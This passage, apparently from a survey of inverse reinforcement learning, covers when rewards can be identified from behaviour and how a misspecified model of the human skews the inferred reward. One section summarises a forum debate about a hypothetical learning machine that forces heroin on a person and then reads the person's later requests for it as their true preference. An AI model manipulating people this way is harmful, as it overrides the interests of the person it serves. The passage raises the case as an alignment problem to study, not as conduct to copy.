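The feasible set is the set of all rewards that explain the observed behaviour. It is largest under perfect optimisation, where a reward only has to make the observed action at least as good as any other in each state the demonstrator visits. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that meets it. Softmax choice rules out most of these rewards. For example, doubling the corridor reward raises the probability of turning left from 0.731 to 0.881, so an observer who knows the temperature can recover the reward's scale.

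Two other changes are harder to rule out. The first is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it as choosing any number Φ(*s*) for each state and adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 5 for one room and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, shaping adds 4.5 to the reward for entering the room and subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving it. If the agent leaves one step after entering, the loss of 5 is discounted to the equivalent of 4.5 at entry, so the two cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

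The other change moves reward between an action and the states it leads to, while keeping each action's expected reward the same. Skalse and colleagues call it *S′-redistribution*. Unlike shaping, it depends on the dynamics.

Together, the two changes turn the room reward into the action reward. If we ignore discounting and set Φ to 1 for room L and 0 elsewhere, shaping moves the reward of 1 from being in room L to entering it, which doesn't change the forecast in any building. Redistribution then moves the reward from entering room L to turning left. This doesn't change the forecast as long as the left corridor leads to room L, but it reverses the forecast if the corridor no longer leads there.

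Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for softmax choice. Let λ be the temperature, *T* the dynamics and π the observed policy. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Then exactly one reward produces π and makes those numbers the values of the states:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′).

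So the policy leaves one free number per state. For example, on a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a reward has 400 entries. The four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers and 100 remain free. Setting every *v* to zero gives the log-probability reward, which holds the same information as the lookup table.

Cao and colleagues explain why this matters by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does. A reward that reproduces decisions made under the old policy is therefore not enough to forecast decisions under a new one.

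One way to resolve the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as adversarial IRL can do. In the hall, that sets *a* to zero and leaves *d* = 1. The assumption needs support from other evidence, since the person's choices are equally consistent with a liking for left turns.

### Watching the same goal in a second environment

Demonstrations from the swapped building would determine *a* and *d* without that assumption. If the person turns left 26.9% of the time there, then *a* − *d* = −1. Combined with *a* + *d* = 1, this gives *a* = 0 and *d* = 1.

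Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general when two demonstrators have the same reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or have different discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. Each demonstrator's policy leaves one unknown number per state, so two demonstrators and |*S*| states give 2|*S*| unknowns. The formula above must give the same reward for both demonstrators, which yields one linear equation for every state and action. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the equations can never determine all the unknowns. The reward is therefore recoverable up to a constant if and only if the equations have rank 2|*S*| − 1, meaning that 2|*S*| − 1 of them are independent.

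The condition is easy to meet when the dynamics have no special structure. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 for all 100 seeds. On a 100-cell grid, the condition was met as long as the agent's moves went astray at different rates in the two environments.

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value. The weather is an example. A bonus for every sunny day doesn't affect anyone's choices, because nobody can control the weather, so an observer can't tell from those choices whether the bonus exists.

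But for the same reason, a forecaster doesn't need to know about such a bonus, and Rolland and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough for prediction. The condition is that watching a third demonstrator, in a third environment, would not narrow the feasible set further than the first two demonstrators already have. If it holds, every reward that fits the first two demonstrators also gives the right policy in the third environment. If it fails, some reward fits both demonstrators but gives a suboptimal policy there.

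They tested this on a grid with 400 states, in which a random wind pushes the agent. Four demonstrators, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions, although the reward remained unidentified. They found the same in a standard model of company investment, where productivity is exogenous. Two demonstrators gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to recover the reward fully, but the recovered reward still predicted behaviour in a third environment with far more volatile productivity. When the researchers also specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the algorithm recovered it exactly.

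These are the most encouraging results for the idea that a reward transfers. They apply when the demonstrators share one reward and follow the assumed model exactly, and the observer knows their policies.

### Environments that are different, but barely

A real observer has to estimate each policy from a limited number of demonstrations, so a yes-or-no condition can mislead. Suppose that in a second building each corridor leads to the wrong room 1% of the time. The log-odds of turning left are now *a* + 0.98*d*, a new equation that in principle separates the two rewards. But the room reward predicts 72.7% left turns and the action reward predicts 73.1%. Telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 50,000 choices, compared with about four in the fully swapped building.

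*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an observer could infer the opposite of an agent's goal. The agent moves between states 0 and 1 and is rewarded for being in state 1. In one environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes next, so an agent with the opposite reward would behave exactly the same. In a second environment, one action in one state has a slight effect on where the agent goes next. The rank condition holds however slight this effect is, but if it is small enough, the reward with its sign reversed fits both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly.

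They then move the agent to an environment where it can choose whether to stay in state 1. With their discount factor of 0.9, the softmax equations imply that the agent leaves state 1 on 34% of the occasions when it could stay, whereas the reversed reward predicts 64%. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the example also shows that assuming a state-only reward is not always enough.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its demonstrations cannot detect, and geometrically this set is a flat surface through the space of rewards. With imperfect data, each environment confines the true reward to a band around such a surface, and the reward must lie where the bands cross. If the surfaces are nearly parallel, the crossing is long and thin and contains rewards that are far apart. The relevant measure is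 the second *principal angle* between the surfaces, θ<sub>2</sub>. (The first is always zero, because adding a constant is undetectable everywhere.)

They measure transfer as the amount of true reward lost by planning with the learned one, with a bonus for randomness included. For softmax choice, a small loss also means that the predicted choices are close to the real ones. They proved that if the demonstrators in both environments are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

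ε̂ / (*C* sin²(θ<sub>2</sub>/2)),

where *C* depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

The guarantee is also very loose. For softmax choice, with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a temperature of 1, one factor in 1/*C* is *e*<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million. The fit in the original environments would have to be almost perfect to guarantee a tolerable loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case and leave open when better constants are possible. In their simulation, with demonstrators in a north wind and an east wind, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind when stronger winds made the angle larger. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each environment.

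The theorem for a single environment guarantees only local transfer. The loss stays small if the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones, even though the observer has not identified the reward. A reward learned on one city's roads might therefore work after minor roadworks, but the theorem gives no useful assurance about a very different city.

### Forecasts that do not depend on which reward is right

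Economists have asked whether all the rewards in the feasible set lead to the same forecast for a particular change, which is often a more useful question in practice. If they do, the choice among them doesn't matter. Economists call such a forecast an *identified counterfactual* and call the reward a payoff function.

Suppose someone offers the person in the hall an extra 0.5 for turning left, measured in the same units as the reward. The log-odds become *a* + *d* + 0.5, which is 1.5 for every member of the feasible set, so they all predict an 82% chance of turning left. Now suppose instead that both rooms become worth twice as much. The log-odds become *a* + 2*d*, or 1 + *d*, so the room reward predicts 88% and the action reward predicts 73%.

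In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) derived the exact condition under which a forecast is identified, for a broad class of changes. The forecast is identified if the change adds an amount fixed in advance to a payoff, as earlier economists had shown, or if it removes an option without altering the dynamics of the others. It generally isn't identified if payoffs change by different percentages or if the dynamics change, as with the corridors.

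Adding an option gives an identified forecast only in the special case where the new option's payoff is a weighted average of existing payoffs and its dynamics meet a matching condition. This explains why the commuter's two rewards disagreed about the new road. Its 22-minute travel time is a weighted average of the bridge's 20 minutes (60%) and the tunnel's 25 (40%), but the same weights would also require 60% of a bridge crossing, and the road crosses no bridge.

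Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the consequences with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost while operating, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers cannot determine all three amounts from the firm's choices alone, so they usually set one of them to zero. Such an assumption is harmless in models of one-off choices but not in dynamic ones, according to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021).

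The simulation compares the true model with two estimated models that fit the firm's choices equally well. The entry probabilities below are for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
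| Chance of entry, entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

In the true model the entry cost is 9, so a fixed subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% subsidy are the same policy. The estimated models forecast the effect of the fixed subsidy exactly, even though their entry costs are badly wrong. They fail on the percentage subsidy because they calculate it from those wrong entry costs. When the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so reducing it by 10% makes entry more expensive, as a tax would, and the forecast moves in the wrong direction.

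The same problem arises with field data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated how American landowners choose between crops and other uses. One version of their model assumed, as earlier work had, that it costs nothing to take land out of crops or keep it out. A second version dropped this assumption and used land sale prices to measure the value of each state, which choices alone don't determine. In that version, taking land out of crops cost about $2,380 an acre on average, and a statistical test rejected the assumption of zero costs. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but their predicted responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, went in different directions.

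Assumptions about the form of the payoff can make some forecasts possible. In the simulated market, the researcher knows how operating profits depend on demand, and the firm cannot affect demand. All three models therefore give the same forecast when the pattern of demand changes, even though this is a change in the dynamics. This agreement depends on having the right form for the payoff.

Weaker assumptions can at least narrow a forecast. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites recent work that uses inequalities between payoffs to bound counterfactual outcomes. In the hall, it might be reasonable to assume that the person likes left turns and room L at least as much as the alternatives. Then *d* lies between 0 and 1, and the forecast after the swap lies between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but a single forecast from an arbitrary reward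 function in the feasible set would hide the uncertainty.

### Choosing when the ambiguity remains

An engineer may need a policy for the new environment when nobody can collect more demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods for choosing such a policy into three groups. The aim is to find a policy that scores well under the demonstrator's true reward, not to predict how often the demonstrator will take each action.

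The swapped corridors show how the methods differ. If each turn and each room is worth between −1 and 1, *d* can range from −1 to 2.

*Best-case* methods take any reward that fits and plan with it. This works if the chosen reward happens to be the true one. In the hall, the resulting policy could always turn left or always turn right, depending on which reward the algorithm returns.

*Worst-case* methods minimise the largest possible expected loss. Always turning left could lose 3 compared with the better choice (if *d* is 2), and so could always turning right (if *d* is −1). Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1.5 in both cases, so a worst-case method would choose it. Such methods can be hard to compute, and Lazzati and Metelli consider them too cautious.

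*Average-case* methods use a prior to weight the rewards in the feasible set and minimise the average loss. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward, and the difficulty is choosing the prior.

Lazzati and Metelli proved that even a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. Suppose a person can turn left, which ends the walk, or turn right, which leads to a choice between two doors. Each of the four moves has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. Turning right is then optimal 64% of the time because the person can pick the better door, so the prior favours policies that lead to more options.

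Lazzati and Metelli replace it with a prior that gives equal weight to every policy the demonstrator might have shown. For softmax choice, these are all the policies whose action probabilities stay above some minimum. They bound the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. They call the average of the feasible set under this prior the *reward centroid*. For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid is 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In a state the demonstrator never visits, it is 1 divided by the number of actions for every action. For softmax choice, if every state is reachable, it is log π(*a* | *s*), up to scale and an added constant.

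This is the log-probability reward again. In the hall, it gives −0.313 for turning left and −1.313 for turning right, and it gives the same amount for both rooms, so a planner using it always turns left after the swap. The uniform prior gives an average *d* of 0.5, which makes the two turns equally good. Both priors look neutral, but they lead to different rankings of the two turns. Lazzati and Metelli's prior has the better claim to neutrality in the original building, but they show that its equal treatment of policies may not carry over to a new building.

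Their simulations are similar but larger. An expert moves around a 10-by-10 grid, and in the new grid every arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. Planning with the centroid mostly makes the agent repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert visited. The expert would want this if it cared about the actions themselves, but it is a mistake if the expert was trying to reach a particular cell. The simulations start from a chosen policy and not from a known reward, so they illustrate the method but don't show which aim the expert had.

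The centroid is a reasonable default for an engineer who knows nothing else. It is easy to estimate because it requires only the expert's policy and the states visited. For the same reason, it cannot provide any information about the new environment that a lookup table doesn't already contain.

### More demonstrations, or different ones

A million more choices in the original hall would let us estimate *a* + *d* to within about 0.005 and would improve the fit, but they would provide no information about *a* − *d*, which determines the forecast after the swap.

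Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for softmax demonstrators and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the demonstrated ones, so more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce it.

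Their algorithm chooses the environment for the next demonstration. It first visits each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

They tested it on simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, from either one environment or a set of ten, and then evaluated it in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were close to each other and some were isolated. The table gives the worst loss in the new environments, multiplied by 100.

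| Method | Source of demonstrations | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | One environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | Ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL | Most informative of the ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

The version in the last row skips the first round of visits and did slightly better than the full algorithm. In the evenly different set, spreading the same 100 demonstrations over ten environments cut the loss from IRL by more than four-fifths. In the unevenly different set, taking the environments in turn helped much less, and choosing them carefully mattered more.

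IRL did worse than behavioural cloning in both sets when it had only one environment to learn from. The simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model exactly, so a wrong model of behaviour cannot explain this result. Planning with a poorly chosen reward from the feasible set can be worse than repeating the old policy.

Villin and colleagues also tried 100 random mazes, each with three goals of unknown worth. Choosing the most informative mazes worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that none of the other cells is worth more than the rest.

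## What a good fit shows when the assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong

The results on transfer so far assume that the demonstrator follows the model of behaviour exactly, but people forget things, put off work and misjudge physics. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed model and how the demonstrator really acts. It doesn't always cause a poor fit, because an algorithm can often still fit the behaviour by inferring a wrong reward.

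### Accurate predictions from a wrong explanation

A reward is a latent variable, like the unrecorded labels in a mixture model, because nobody observes it. Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that good predictions of observed data are weak evidence about latent variables. If some setting of the model's parameters matches reality, fitting the model to enough data will recover that setting, under certain technical conditions. If no setting does, the best-fitting parameters depend on where the data come from.

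He illustrates this by fitting a straight line to points on a curve. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x*² and all the data lie between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The best line, *y* = *x* − 1/6, is never wrong by more than 0.17 in that range, but at *x* = 3 it predicts 2.8, and the true value is 9. Data between 2 and 3 would have given a slope of 5 instead of 1. A million more points between 0 and 1 would leave the line where it is, so the problem isn't overfitting, which comes from having too little data.

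Steinhardt imagines a model of drink purchases in which people want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include temperature. The model might attribute the preference to another variable that tracks temperature, assign more uncertainty to everyone's tastes, or move the drinks' utilities closer together so that noise can account for people switching between drinks. Each of these changes can improve the fit while misrepresenting what the customers want.

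John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* makes a related point using a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Three gears or five could produce the same relationship between crank and wheel, so no amount of data on how the crank and wheel move would reveal which the box contains. The contents matter once someone flips a switch that disconnects the gears. Wentworth says a model has "gears" if it makes predictions about a system's internal parts that someone could check by opening the box.

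Prior knowledge can sometimes supply what the data don't. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. E. T. Jaynes later combined the results with knowledge of how people make dice, and inferred that one die was slightly short along one axis. Anyone with the die and calipers could test that inference. A reward inferred only from choices has had no such test. For a driver, the closest equivalent may be to ask why they made a turn.

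Steinhardt's remedy is to judge a latent variable by how well it predicts in many situations, including ones that never occurred. A utility function then has to be right about every feature that would change an action in one of those situations. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since there are no data from the hypothetical situations. The remedy also can't correct a feature that would never change an action.

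### Options, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans apply this argument to IRL. They discuss three things an observer can get wrong: what the demonstrator could do, knew, and was working towards.

An observer who overestimates someone's options will mistake inability for dislike. Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on all 100 trips because their van is too tall for the tunnel. If the model includes the tunnel as an option, the fitted aversion to delay grows without limit, because only an extreme aversion would explain why the driver never took the slower route. When the flood makes the bridge five minutes slower than the tunnel, the model predicts the tunnel with near certainty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which mistakes about the available options were, in some cases, catastrophic.

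Wrong assumptions about what a person knows have a similar effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew this will infer that they like walking. The observer can also go wrong by assuming that the person has finished learning. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), even methods that allow for human error have tended to assume that the person's policy stays fixed. If a newcomer tries the tunnel a few times to see how long it takes, such a method would infer that they care little about time.

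Steinhardt and Evans simulate a problem with inferring preferences from plans. Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. After observing her wait for six days, a standard softmax model assigns a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finishes, the model treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns to about where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about finishing.

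In another example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. If it gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, its total log loss is 5.6. A model with the right goal that gives each day's actual action a probability of only 94% has a total log loss of 6.2. The model with the right goal therefore fits worse because of a small imperfection elsewhere in it. The two models make different predictions when someone offers the person a shortcut to the goal, since a person who simply enjoyed the task would have no reason to take it.

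The usual sources of data make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies hold many short records of many people, and that even their long records mostly cover what people do online. A log might show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam they were studying for.

### Opposite values behind the same actions

Seeing the demonstrator in more situations would eventually expose all of these mistakes, but it would not necessarily resolve the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

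"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" considers an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly and wants to split it into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into policies. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.

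Scientists often choose among many explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only a little code on top of the policy:

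- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

The true planner and reward also produce the same policy as a pair in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the sign again before planning. The program for this second pair is longer by little more than two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

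These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, though someone could always contrive a language that gives the true pair the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proof, that the true pair is far more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd pairs over the true one.

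The two corridors show what more observation can and cannot do. Suppose the person always turns left, which leads to room L. In the last column of the table, a helper who wants to do what the person values can carry them to either room.

| Planner and reward | Original building | Corridors swapped | Helper's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option; room L is worth 1 | left | right | room L |
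| Picks the worst option; room L is worth −1 | left | right | room R |
| Picks the best option; turning left is worth 1 | left | left | either room |
| Always turns left; nothing has any worth | left | left | either room |

If the person turns right in the swapped building, the last two explanations are wrong. But no building can distinguish the perfect chooser from the perfectly perverse one, just as no road network could distinguish the two drivers with opposite tastes. These two explanations give the same forecast, but they would send the helper to opposite rooms.

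Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring values requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Softmax choice already includes one, that people are more likely to choose what they value more. The theorem is therefore compatible with using IRL with an assumed planner, but the evidence for that planner has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

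### Wanting a drug only after receiving it

In the AI Alignment Forum post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) raised the problem of a machine that can influence the behaviour it learns from. (In CIRL, or cooperative IRL, a machine acts alongside the person whose reward it is learning.) Much of the discussion that followed concerned a person who doesn't want heroin but would ask for more after being forced to take it.

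A commenter called jessicata added numbers to the example. The machine initially assigns a 40% probability to the person liking heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. People report their tastes correctly 80% of the time.

Giving the drug then has an expected value of −1. If the person afterwards said they liked it, the machine's belief would rise to 73% and the estimated value to 2.3. But the machine assigns this answer a probability of only 44%, and its average estimate over both possible answers is still −1, so it does not give the drug.

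Suppose the machine also has a second, more accurate model for forecasting, in which anyone who receives heroin says they like it. If it forecasts the answer with the new model but interprets the answer with the old one, it predicts that its estimate will end up at 2.3, so it gives the drug. Its forecast is correct, but it wrongly counts the answer as evidence of what the person wanted all along, when the drug would have produced that answer whatever they had wanted.

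Jessicata objected that nobody had proposed building such a machine. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that two separate models would be odd. The usual Bayesian approach uses a single model that treats the person's values as fixed before the machine acts, and he argued that such a machine has no reason to manipulate the evidence. But he accepted that a good model of how behaviour depends on values would be very difficult to build.

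Armstrong replied that he meant a different case, in which the machine assumes people always choose optimally. It can then fit everything the person does with a reward that is negative for heroin in general but positive for heroin after a forced dose. With this reward, the machine correctly predicts that the person will refuse the drug before the forced dose and ask for it afterwards.

The two sets of choices don't show whether the forced dose was good for the person. If the person has no say in the dose, adding 100 to the reward for everything that happens afterwards doesn't change any of their choices, so the inferred reward can predict those choices well and still be disastrously wrong about what the person values. The bonus for sunny weather was undetectable in the same way, but it was harmless to forecasts of behaviour because nobody controls the weather. This machine controls the injection,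 and if it maximised the inferred reward, it would give the injection because doing so adds 100.

### Learning how people err

If the assumed planner is wrong, one response is to learn the planner from data too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version, for a total of 12 types. A neural network served as the planner, and the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards until the two together reproduced the demonstrators' choices.

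To get around Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, they added one of two assumptions. In one version they knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. They also tried leaving out this initial training.

The table gives averages over the 12 types. The middle column is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner collects when it plans with the inferred reward. The right column is how often the inferred planner and reward together predict the demonstrator's actions after the walls move.

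| Planner | Reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect optimisation | 67% | 59% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 80% | 59% |
| Learned network, some rewards known | 90% | 60% |
| Learned network, near-optimal start | 86% | 61% |
| Learned network, no near-optimal start | 3% | 69% |
| Exact calculation, no network | 72% | 24% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming a wrong one. The network without a near-optimal start predicted actions best, even in new layouts, so a test of action prediction alone would have ranked it first, but its inferred reward was almost worthless. Its reward score was the same for all 12 types of demonstrator, which suggests that training barely changed the reward and fitted the behaviour almost entirely by changing the planner.

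The exact calculation had the opposite result. When the demonstrator was optimal, acting on the reward it inferred collected 98% of the maximum, but the calculation predicted only 26% of the demonstrator's actions, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible moves.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases helped little compared with the loss from using a network, since the learned networks scored only about 87% with the same optimal demonstrators. That comparison favours the exact calculation, because its assumption was true for those demonstrators. When the demonstrator was optimal apart from softmax noise, the exact calculation's score fell to 9%, while the learned networks still scored about 90%.

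Another approach is to model one kind of error in detail. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people plan well but have false beliefs about the dynamics. Someone who underestimates gravity will fire a spacecraft's engine too late, even though the plan would have worked if gravity were as weak as they believe. The researchers first observe a person doing tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. They then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. They need several known tasks, because with only one they could infer that the person believes every action leads straight to the goal.

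In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum-causal-entropy IRL failed to recover the reward of a demonstrator with false beliefs, but it succeeded when given a learned estimate of those beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this approach.

The researchers also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added software that replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

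This is good evidence that the method learned something useful about the players' beliefs. Part of the improvement may have come from slower flight, since the assistance cut the average speed by 30%. Also, the experiment with people did not test whether the method could recover a reward. The method instead inferred where they wanted the craft to go next.

### How accurate the model of behaviour has to be

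No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can, but they argue that it usually won't.

Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who is as close as desired to the assumed model, yet the reward inferred from the demonstrations is badly wrong. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so they think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

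Their positive result requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, at a rate of at least *c*, as the reward's parameters change. In that case,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model of behaviour,

where the error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities. This is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

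Their experiments agreed with this. On small grids, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. In Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, they cloned a policy from the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the cloned policy, the error in the inferred position shrank. They saw no case where a small error in the model produced a terrible inferred reward.

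However, the corridor example does not meet the condition on *c*, because its reward is ambiguous. Raising *a* (the preference for left turns) and lowering *d* (the preference for room L) by the same amount changes nothing, so the curve is flat in that direction, *c* is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, and each of their experiments had only one unknown number.

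Two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion by considering every possible reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines when an inferred reward is equivalent to the true one, for example because both rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures the distance between the two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if their rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove in the later paper that a softmax model is robust to an error only if the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for some other reward close to the true one.

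A wrong temperature meets this condition. If the commuter's temperature is really 2, not 1, the true cost of a minute is 0.554, not 0.277. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the choices, so the forecast that 70% of trips will use the new road doesn't change. In a related result, Villin and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator acts on a slightly wrong version of the true reward, the learned reward performs about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, apart from error due to limited data.

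Even a slightly wrong discount factor fails the condition. Potential shaping adds rewards and penalties that cancel at one particular discount factor. A reward of 450 for entering a room and a penalty of 500 for leaving one step later cancel at 0.9, but the visit is worth 5 at 0.89 and −5 at 0.91. Larger rewards and penalties make the visit's value sensitive to even smaller differences. The same is true of errors in the dynamics. An action that leads to 500 or −500 with equal probability has an expected value of zero, but this rises to 10 if the probability of the good result is 51%. An observer who is slightly wrong about either the discount factor or the dynamics can therefore fit the policy perfectly with a reward that is very far from the true one.

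Tiny errors in the observed policy can also be serious. If room L is worth 0.01 more than room R, softmax choice predicts 50.25% left turns, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%. The goals are opposite, but the predictions differ by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between parameters, which in this case would be only 0.0004.

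These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards that fit include a bad one, but they acknowledge that restricting the candidates might exclude it. Hong and colleagues studied a setting like that of a researcher who knows the relevant features and has only a few weights to estimate. Skalse and Abate's theorems are more relevant to a neural network that can assign any reward to any state.

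### Values that nobody has had the chance to show

Even a perfect account of someone's choices leaves out any preference they have never had to act on. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalisation problem*. He would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but none of his choices has ever shown this.

People make such predictions easily, even about strangers. De Font-Reaulx attributes this to most values depending on more basic ones. Someone who knows that a person values their health, and that scorpions are dangerous, can infer that the person would want to avoid scorpions. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic worth plus the difference it makes to other things the person values.

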